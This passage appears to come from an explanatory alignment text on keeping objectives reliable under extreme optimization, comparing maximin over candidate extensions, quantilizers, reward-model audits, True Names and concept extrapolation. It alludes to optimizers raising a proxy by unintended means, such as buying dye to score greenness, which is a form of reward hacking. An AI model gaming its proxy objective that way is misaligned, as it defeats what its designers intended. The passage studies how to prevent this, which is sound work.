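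If no extension is clearly right, the system can act cautiously by maximizing the lowest score that any candidate gives. This is safer than maximizing the average. If the candidates are greenness and grain, a program that maximized their average would still buy dye, but dye alone would not raise the lowest score. This method is cautious only where the candidates disagree, whereas a quantilizer is equally cautious everywhere.

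### Evidence available in advance

Designers need evidence that an objective will hold at an extreme before an optimizer gets there. The proposals offer different kinds.

| Proposal | Evidence available beforehand | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward a cause of the goal | The goal responds to moderate changes in the proxy | Whether it keeps responding, and whether the optimizer has other ways to raise the proxy |
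| Train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features | It resists planted features and picks better answers up to some N | The quality of its highest-scoring answers at larger N |
| Find a True Name | A proof that covers every strategy | Whether the real system satisfies the proof's assumptions |
| Extrapolate concepts | Candidate extensions agree or disagree about examples of the new conditions | Whether any candidate is right |

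A True Name offers the best evidence, because only a proof covers strategies that nobody has tried. But nobody has found a True Name for human values, or for anything as broad as a helpful answer. Gui and colleagues propose an audit for reward models, in which developers label a sample of answers for true quality, use half the questions to choose a limit on N, and use the other half to check that the limit helps. The audit doesn't cover larger samples, and they advise, "Never extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool size". A developer who relies on the audit still has to limit optimization to the tested range.

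Concept extrapolation is better at showing that an objective is unsettled than at showing that it will hold. A planner who compared the straight line with the quadratic would see that their predictions differ at 500 kg, and would know to test higher doses before using them. But if the planner compared the straight line only with the curve that follows the quadratic up to 100 kg and then continues straight, either one would lead to the dose that ruins the harvest.
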